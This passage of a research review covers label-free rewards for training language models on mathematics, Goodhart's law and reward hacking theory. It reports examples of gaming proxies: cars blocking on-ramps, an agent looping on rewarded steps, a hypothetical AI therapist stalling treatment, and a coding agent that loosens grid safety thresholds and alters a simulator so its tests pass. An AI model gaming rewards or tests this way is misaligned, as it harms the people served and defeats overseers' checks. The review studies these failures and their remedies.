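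On MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Sharpening shouldn't have this effect, because it can make a model's first attempt as accurate as its vote but shouldn't make the vote itself more accurate. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found a smaller effect on problems that the model had not trained on. Of 66 hard problems with a wrong majority answer before training, 13 had a right one afterwards, about three times the rate that chance variation between samples would produce. Only 3 of 68 changed from right to wrong.

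Zuo and colleagues suggest that the reward is mostly accurate even when the label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave the right label for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly earned no reward. The paper calls this a "lucky hit". It can't be the whole explanation, though. When the label is wrong, every answer that earns a reward is also wrong, so training on that question still pushes the model towards a mistake. The share of correct rewards doesn't show this, just as a reward model's accuracy doesn't show which of its errors matter.

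The improvement must therefore come from other questions. He and colleagues chose six problems for which the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer, and trained a small Qwen model on them one at a time. The model grew more confident in its mistakes, but its answers to two problems outside the training changed from wrong to right.

### How errors cancel across a batch

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole update, which adds together the gradients from every question in the batch. Their model trained on 256 questions at a time, with 16 answers each. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it, so the effect of training on a mislabelled question's answers depends almost entirely on the rest of the batch.

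Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the sum that correct labels would produce and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the sum that majority labels produce. They differ only because of the questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the second sum into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $b$ only changes the length of the step, like a different learning rate. The part that can lead the model astray is $E_\perp$, and they define misdirection as its length relative to the true update, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert$. It obeys

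$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of them whose majority answer is wrong. $s_e$ is the typical length of one question's error, and $s_g$ is the typical length of one question's true gradient. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors of different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for their true gradients. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated.

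Suppose 40 per cent of labels are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally long, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors are unrelated, so that $\rho_e = 0$, misdirection is 0.63 for a single question, 0.26 for a batch of 256 and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. It falls because the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of their number, as in a random walk, while the shared part of the true signal grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors are as aligned as the signal, with $\rho_e = 0.02$, misdirection is still 0.45 for a batch of 256 and never falls below 0.4.

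Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base. Its true gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of the 76 questions in the first batch where the majority answer was wrong.

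Wilson and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates in five models. True updates, which are computed from correct labels, differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and used the agreement between the two halves' true updates as the standard. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The last column corrects for the limited number of questions and can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

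| Model | True update vs true update | Majority update vs true update | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The update from majority labels points in almost the same direction as the update from correct labels, although the uncertainty for the two Llama models is about ±0.07. These figures exclude questions where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because correct labels give no gradient there.

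If this account is right, it should matter less how many labels are wrong than whether they are wrong in the same way. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random, and they flipped about the same share by a rule that withheld the reward from the longest right answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true update:

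| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30 per cent of rewards flipped at random, a right answer receives 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is smaller but has the same direction. By contrast, the shared rule favours short answers on every question, and at 30 per cent this preference outweighs correctness. Random flips still make learning slower and noisier, which may be why performance fell when Chen and colleagues flipped the rewards of wrong answers.

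Confidence rewards also favour one kind of answer everywhere. After a correction for length, the self-certainty update had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true update in the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 in the two Llama models.

### Where the equivalence ends

Two training runs can agree closely at each step and still produce models that perform differently. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority labels and once with correct ones. After 20 steps, first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct ones. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority labels, but to 84.5 per cent with correct ones.

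A larger batch did not clearly help. With 512 questions per step, the model was still behind after 10 steps, though the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The errors of different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues don't claim that this explains the whole gap.

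The labels also have to come from the current model. When the researchers relabelled the answers from step 20 using the votes of the original model, the labels were nearly as accurate (33 per cent correct instead of 35), but the update contained 63 per cent of the true signal instead of 98.

### How training collapses

Wilson et al.'s runs lasted 26 steps, and longer runs usually degrade. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and found that training with the majority reward at first matched or beat training with correct labels on three sets of test problems. The model then agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. They tuned four settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

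How the model failed depended on the reward. It degraded most slowly under majority vote and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the fragments' probabilities. If every fragment has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 fragments scores 0.35 and one of 100 fragments scores 0.00003. Rewards that average confidence over the answer avoid this problem but led to repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a long stretch of it raises the average.

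Whether a model collapsed also depended on the number of questions. He and colleagues ran 600 steps in every case and saw no collapse with 128 questions or fewer, but runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. A run on 32 questions chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong still improved the model's scores on other problems. The researchers suspect that a small set of questions only changes the model locally.

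Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. Suppose every question has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the model gives plus with probability $p$. With a vote among three samples, the average push towards plus is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

If one question has $p = 0.6$ and another has $p = 0.4$, the pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel. If a chance fluctuation then makes plus slightly more likely on every question, raising the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039 and no longer cancel. Any parameter that affects all the questions alike, such as a general preference for plus, receives the net push and grows. Once the model is confident, with probabilities above about 0.79 and below about 0.21, the same fluctuation shrinks instead.

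The outcome of training therefore depends on whether the model settles on a separate answer to each question before the shared preference takes over. In a larger set, each question gets a smaller share of the training, so its answer takes longer to settle, while every question strengthens the shared preference. Above a critical number of questions, the model gives the same answer to all of them, and the errors Wilson and colleagues discuss are no longer unrelated.

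Ding tested the idea on a small network that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The network never collapsed when it had no parameter that could push all its answers the same way, but it did once Ding restored such a parameter. A bonus for giving the two answers equally often kept them balanced, but they followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. Predictions of whether the network would collapse, based on measurements taken before training, were right in only 71 per cent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time.

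The starting model matters at least as much as the reward. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed stable throughout. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that with about 1,000 questions, the majority reward helped only Qwen models specialized in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps. Training with the self-certainty reward collapsed in every setting, while He and colleagues had better results with a separately tuned version over a single pass through the data.

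Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Llama models often reached right answers through steps that didn't justify them. The majority reward worked when the researchers first trained a Llama model on written-out reasoning, and worked better if they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Training on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not make the reward work.

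### Rewards with no information

Some models improve even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

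One explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch such a model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This possibility also makes the rise from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent harder to interpret, since it was measured on the same model and test.

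Another possible explanation is clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. The limit is proportional, so at 20 per cent a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training with random rewards might therefore strengthen habits the model already has, such as working through problems in code, which happens to help Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. The explanations are still in dispute, and *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

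*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a more general account, in which a prompt brings out useful behaviour the model is already capable of and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it. Even when the question was a string of random tokens, training went differently depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem.

Prabhudesai and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a reward adds beyond this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards, including one that only checked whether the answer was in the required format. These are the average scores, in per cent, over five sets of questions:

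| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 |
| Random | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 55.9 |
| Low entropy | 57.7 |

The random reward did no better than the format reward, so this model may have learned little more from it than how to present an answer. The other three rewards produced further gains. The entropy reward's lead over majority vote comes entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

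### Compared with a verifiable reward

Wilson and colleagues collected published comparisons and calculated what share of the gain from correct labels each label-free method recovered, which ranged from 55 to 111 per cent. Both TTRL results were above 100 per cent, but the TTRL models had trained on the test questions, unlike the models they were compared with. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on the same MATH-500 questions with the correct answers, TTRL's score was close to that model's but did not exceed it.

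The evidence for self-certainty is stronger. On the same training problems, rewarding self-certainty beat rewarding matches with correct labels by 2.2 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 points for one with 14 billion, but it did worse in the other four comparisons.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B with an even simpler reward, which only penalizes length. The model averaged 63.1 per cent, compared with 62.6 when trained with correct labels and 41.0 before training. Answers were limited to 4,000 tokens, and the researchers suspect that the penalty helped mainly by making the model finish within that limit. The same reward made Llama-3.1-8B worse from the start. Because all the label-free runs eventually collapsed, the researchers stopped each one when its accuracy on a validation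 set peaked. Finding that peak requires correct answers, so the method still needed some labels.

Majority-vote rewards could plausibly produce an early lead because they vary on more questions, giving the model more to learn from. In Wilson and colleagues' first batch, correct labels gave the model's answers different rewards on only 164 of 256 questions, while the vote often did so on the others too. But when the researchers included those other questions, the majority-vote update became longer without pointing any closer to the update from correct labels, so the extra signal had no clear value.

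The evidence that label-free rewards can come close to matching verifiable rewards is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can beat them. The wins are a few points at most, nearly all with Qwen models, and all in short runs or runs stopped at a good moment. Label-free rewards are most useful when nobody has the answers, but in that case the designer can't directly tell when the model's growing agreement with itself no longer indicates that its answers are correct.

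## How a correlate comes apart from the goal

A language model's answers are more likely to be right when they are consistent, but training the model for consistency makes consistency a poor sign of correctness. Other correlates can fail in the same way, because a correlation measured on an agent's behaviour may not hold after training on the correlate changes that behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants shorter commutes and rewards average speed, a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so nothing in normal driving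 showed that blocking one could produce high speeds and long commutes together.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in a paper on monetary policy. How badly a correlation breaks down depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can get. Suppose a designer scores candidate policies by their true quality, which ranges from −3 to 3, plus an error. Nearly all the errors are tiny, but one candidate in a thousand gets an extra 100 points by chance. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 candidates works well, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of them has the large error. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten have the large error, and the best of those ten almost always gets the highest score. Searching 10,000 candidates therefore finds a policy only about as good as searching 10 does.

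*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes mathematical results on this pattern. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, optimizing the correlate further keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

### What a completely safe proxy requires

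Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy could never make things worse. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally and wants as many clean as possible. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning both of the other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more.

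This second proxy is safe only if the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. If it can also choose at random, cleaning only the attic every time earns 1 from the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns only 0.9 but leaves 1.9 rooms clean on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every environment. When all policies that can act at random are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. When the choice is limited to a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies beyond these two cases always exist.

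Training can adjust a neural network's action probabilities continuously, so by this standard practically every correlate in the earlier sections is hackable, including those that helped. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward could count as hackable because the robot might solve climate change instead of washing the dishes, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that behavior. They recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

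### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Whether training will actually reach a harmful policy depends on the path it takes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this path geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

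The expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by their rewards, $\eta^\pi \cdot R$. The frequencies that policies can produce form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward defines the direction in which the return rises fastest. Two rewards rank all policies identically only if their directions are the same, ignoring any component that no policy can affect.

Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the shape, it can move straight in that direction, and the true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Once the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

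Suppose a policy controls two quantities, $x$ and $y$, which both start at 0. The true reward is $x - y/2$ and the proxy is $x + y$, so the angle between them is about 72 degrees. $x$ can rise to 1 and $y$ to 3. Training on the proxy raises both equally until $x$ reaches its limit, and the true reward is then 0.5. After that only $y$ can grow, so the proxy climbs from 2 to 4 while the true reward falls to −0.5, below its starting value.

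Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, and found them in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure depends on their choice of proxies, which blended the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. They calculated the policies from full knowledge of each environment, so poor exploration and noisy data can't explain the falls. The falls were less severe for agents that gave less weight to rewards in the distant future.

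The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most $\theta$. A step can't lower the true reward if its direction is within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's. The designer can check this without knowing the true reward, because the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path turns away from its direction. Training should stop at policy $\pi_i$ if the next step would give

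$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert,$$

where $R_{\text{proxy}}$ leaves out any part that no policy can affect. In the example, the path turns 45 degrees away from the proxy when $x$ reaches its limit, and the proxy's rate of increase drops to 0.71 of its maximum. Since $\sin 72°$ is 0.95, the rule stops training just before the true reward would fall. If the designer had known that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the rule would have let training continue, because every true reward that close to the proxy would still have been rising.

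The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual reward would have kept rising. It also offers no protection if the real angle is larger than the designer assumed.

### Correlation under a base policy

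Designers rarely know the angle between a proxy and their goal over all possible behaviour. They may have a better idea of how well the two agree in ordinary behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition on this. They choose a base policy $\pi_0$, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and consider the states and actions it produces. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of these state-action pairs. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

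$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0,$$

where $J$ is now the average reward per step (with later steps counting for less), and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A mediocre result therefore doesn't count as hacking if it still beats the starting point.

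Even when a proxy correlates highly with the true reward, the two can differ greatly in rare situations. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the base policy encounters a certain situation once every 1,000 steps. The true reward there could be 19 standard deviations below average even if the proxy is average, because such a rare situation barely affects the correlation. If the situation occurs once in a million steps, the true reward could be 600 standard deviations below average. A new policy that spent a tenth of its time in the first situation could lower the average true reward by about 1.9 standard deviations.

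Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this danger:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_0)}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\mu_\pi/\mu_0 - 1]$, measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. In the example it is about 9.8, which makes the square-root term in the bound about 1.9, the same as the possible loss. The new policy must therefore gain more than 1.9 standard deviations of proxy reward before the bound guarantees any improvement. One way to use the bound is to train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

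Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence instead, which grows with the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_0$. When the new policy spends a tenth of its time in the one-in-1,000 situation, those visits add 10 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.46 to the KL divergence. For the one-in-a-million situation, they add 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence and 1.15 to the KL divergence, so the KL penalty increases little despite the extra danger.

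Developers also usually penalize a policy only for choosing different actions than the base policy would in the same situation. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the states the policy reaches would discourage this. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

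Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulations and two others. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost. In the tomato world, the proxy also rewards a watering robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. These are median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
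|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty on states and actions turned a harmful proxy into a helpful one in all four simulations. In the traffic and glucose tasks, training on the penalized proxy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. In the tomato world, it achieved more than training on the true reward. However, the table reports each method at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, and a designer who needs a proxy couldn't use the true reward to choose the weight.

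Training a language model without a penalty lowered its true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The "true reward" was the score from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the language model could exploit this larger model too with enough training.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

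Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the proxy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the new policy should maximize

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_0) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]\big)^2}.$$

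The subtraction under the second root reduces the penalty because the proxy cannot rise without some change in behaviour. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.36, the earlier bound guarantees a true gain of 0.175 standard deviations and this bound guarantees 0.20.

The new method directly optimizes the worst case, so it unsurprisingly had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It was also competitive on the original true rewards. In a broader test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, with 1,000 randomly chosen true rewards at each of several correlations, the new method generally had a higher average and less variation. The older method also became more robust when Liu and colleagues spent longer training its estimator of how unusual a state was, so some of the new method's improvement came from better estimates.

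A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out some implausible worst cases. It did better when the assumption held, but worse when the true reward depended on features it hadn't seen in training.

Both versions still require knowing $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, and they acknowledge having no principled way to choose it. For any policy that raises the proxy, assuming a higher correlation automatically improves the calculated worst case, so a good worst-case score isn't evidence that the assumed correlation is right. Assuming a very low correlation can make the policy too cautious to be useful.

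### Means mistaken for ends

An agent rewarded for useful steps may repeat a step instead of using it to reach the goal. Even a small reward for a step can cause a large loss, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows with a three-state example.

The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. It can try to move to an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. Each step in the intermediate state gives a reward of $-1$. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of $M$ once and then returns the agent to the common state. The best policy is always to move.

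Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the training reward also gives the agent 5 for each step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Moving on would earn $(100+5)/102 \approx 1.03$ per step, but staying earns 5, so the agent stays forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

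The paper proves a more general result for this environment. Let $V_*(s)$ measure how promising state $s$ is, based on the future rewards the best policy would collect from it. Training on a mix of the true reward and any fixed share of $V_*$, however small, leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

The environment makes this possible because the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the cycle would take only four steps, and the same reward of 5 would do no harm. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles through the same targets and never finished. Motif reduced this risk in NetHack by giving much less reward each time a message was repeated. Under potential-based shaping, staying in a promising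 state would earn no extra reward.

Human feedback can produce the same mistake even if nobody intends to reward steps. When people compare two short clips, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard way to learn a reward from such choices assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip, so it treats the promising position as valuable in itself. The paper proves that if people choose this way between single moves, with enough comparisons the learned reward becomes $V_*$ plus a constant.

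The paper's hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A therapist may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and professional therapists would recognize that as progress. An AI rewarded for this progress might keep repeating the exercise and never move on to longer ones, since a cured patient would have no further sessions.

### From a flawed proxy to catastrophe

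In the pandemic and traffic simulations, a designer could discard the bad policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to cause a catastrophe when its reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent achieved them.

Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward function, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

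In the simplest version of the argument, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of all the others, and a fraction $p$ of them are safe. Each outcome has a probability $q$ of being within the agent's reach. The designer has to write the proxy before learning which ones are, and the agent then picks the reachable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe with probability $v$, where $v$ is greater than $p$, the proxy must contain at least

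$$\frac{1}{q}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/q$ is there because most outcomes are out of reach, so the designer has to provide many alternatives.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a billion is reachable, and the designer accepts a 50 per cent chance of safety, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small for AI training. For a coding agent, the paper suggests millions or billions of terabytes, on the basis that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. To need a terabyte per alternative, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than correctly guessing trillions of coin tosses in a row.

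Safe outcomes could be that rare if most possible outcomes resemble random noise. But a designer can rule out noise all at once, whereas under the independence assumption, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. An extended version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes but none between them. Real reward models depend on generalizing to answers that nobody has rated, so the bound may greatly overstate how much information they need.

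The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is reachable is unrelated to whether it is good, that the proxy never changes, and that the agent knows its environment and fully maximizes the proxy. Under these conditions, the danger comes from the agent's competence. For example, a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, which a less capable agent couldn't do.

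Another theorem in the paper shows that weaker optimization can help. For any limit on the information a proxy may contain, however small, under mild conditions some proxy within that limit does better than an uninformed policy when optimized to some limited strength. This matches the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues found, although the theorem doesn't help a designer find the right strength. The results also don't show how a trained language model will behave. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and the paper leaves open when such models are safe.

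### What the remedies cost

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but the designer has to know when to stop. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point where optimizing a proxy starts to harm the goal, because that would require an exact description of the goal, and designers use proxies because they lack one. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. However, a designer who can't write the goal down may still be able to judge results, and can then test the model at intervals and return to the best earlier version, as Zhang, Cheng and Chu did with label-free rewards. This requires human judgements or correct answers, and it works only if the tests reveal the harm before it becomes irreversible.

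A penalty for departing from a base policy lets training continue, but it also discourages good behaviour that the base policy rarely produces. It therefore works poorly with curiosity and novelty bonuses, which are meant to lead the agent to unfamiliar states. An agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge at random almost never reaches a key, so a strong penalty for departing from random play would prevent most of the progress that the bonus makes possible.

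Fading out the indirect reward preserves its early benefit without leaving a permanent incentive. In the three-state example, moving on becomes the best policy again once the reward for the intermediate state drops below 0.99. But the agent still has to discover this, and an agent that has learned to stay 9,999 times out of 10,000 will rarely try moving on. If the reward fades too soon, the agent loses the guidance before it can reach the goal alone. Count-based bonuses partly avoid this problem because they fade as the agent gains experience rather than on a fixed schedule.

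Once an agent succeeds often enough to learn from the true objective, the designer can switch to it completely. The small model in the puzzle experiment did best when pass@1 training followed pass@k training. The switch requires an objective that is correct and easy to score. In NetHack, the check for finding the oracle was part of the task's own reward, and the hallucinating agent still exploited that check.

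If no such objective exists, the designer can keep correcting the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proposes that the agent keep learning people's preferences as it works, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could use their stopping rule to tell when they need more information about the true reward. Training would then pause for new feedback and resume with a smaller angle $\theta$. This approach requires human attention for as long as training continues.

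## Rewarding steps or human choice instead of outcomes

If an agent can exploit a reward for outcomes, its designer may do better to reward something else. Researchers have tried rewarding problem-solving systems for each step that looks right. They have also tried rewarding assistants for actions that leave a person with more choices, so that nobody has to guess what the person wants.

### Judging each step

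Rewarding a solution only for its final answer gives full credit to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it doesn't show which step went wrong when a solution fails. A process reward model (PRM) is meant to fix both problems. This network learns to judge individual steps from labels on those steps, whereas an outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether final answers were right.

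The best-known early comparison is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A PRM learned from these labels to estimate the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. It scores a whole solution by the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$, the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

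The researchers then generated many solutions to each problem and used each reward model to select one. The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems (the set now called MATH-500), while the ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM scored 72.9 per cent, the ORM 63.8 per cent and the majority vote 61.3 per cent.

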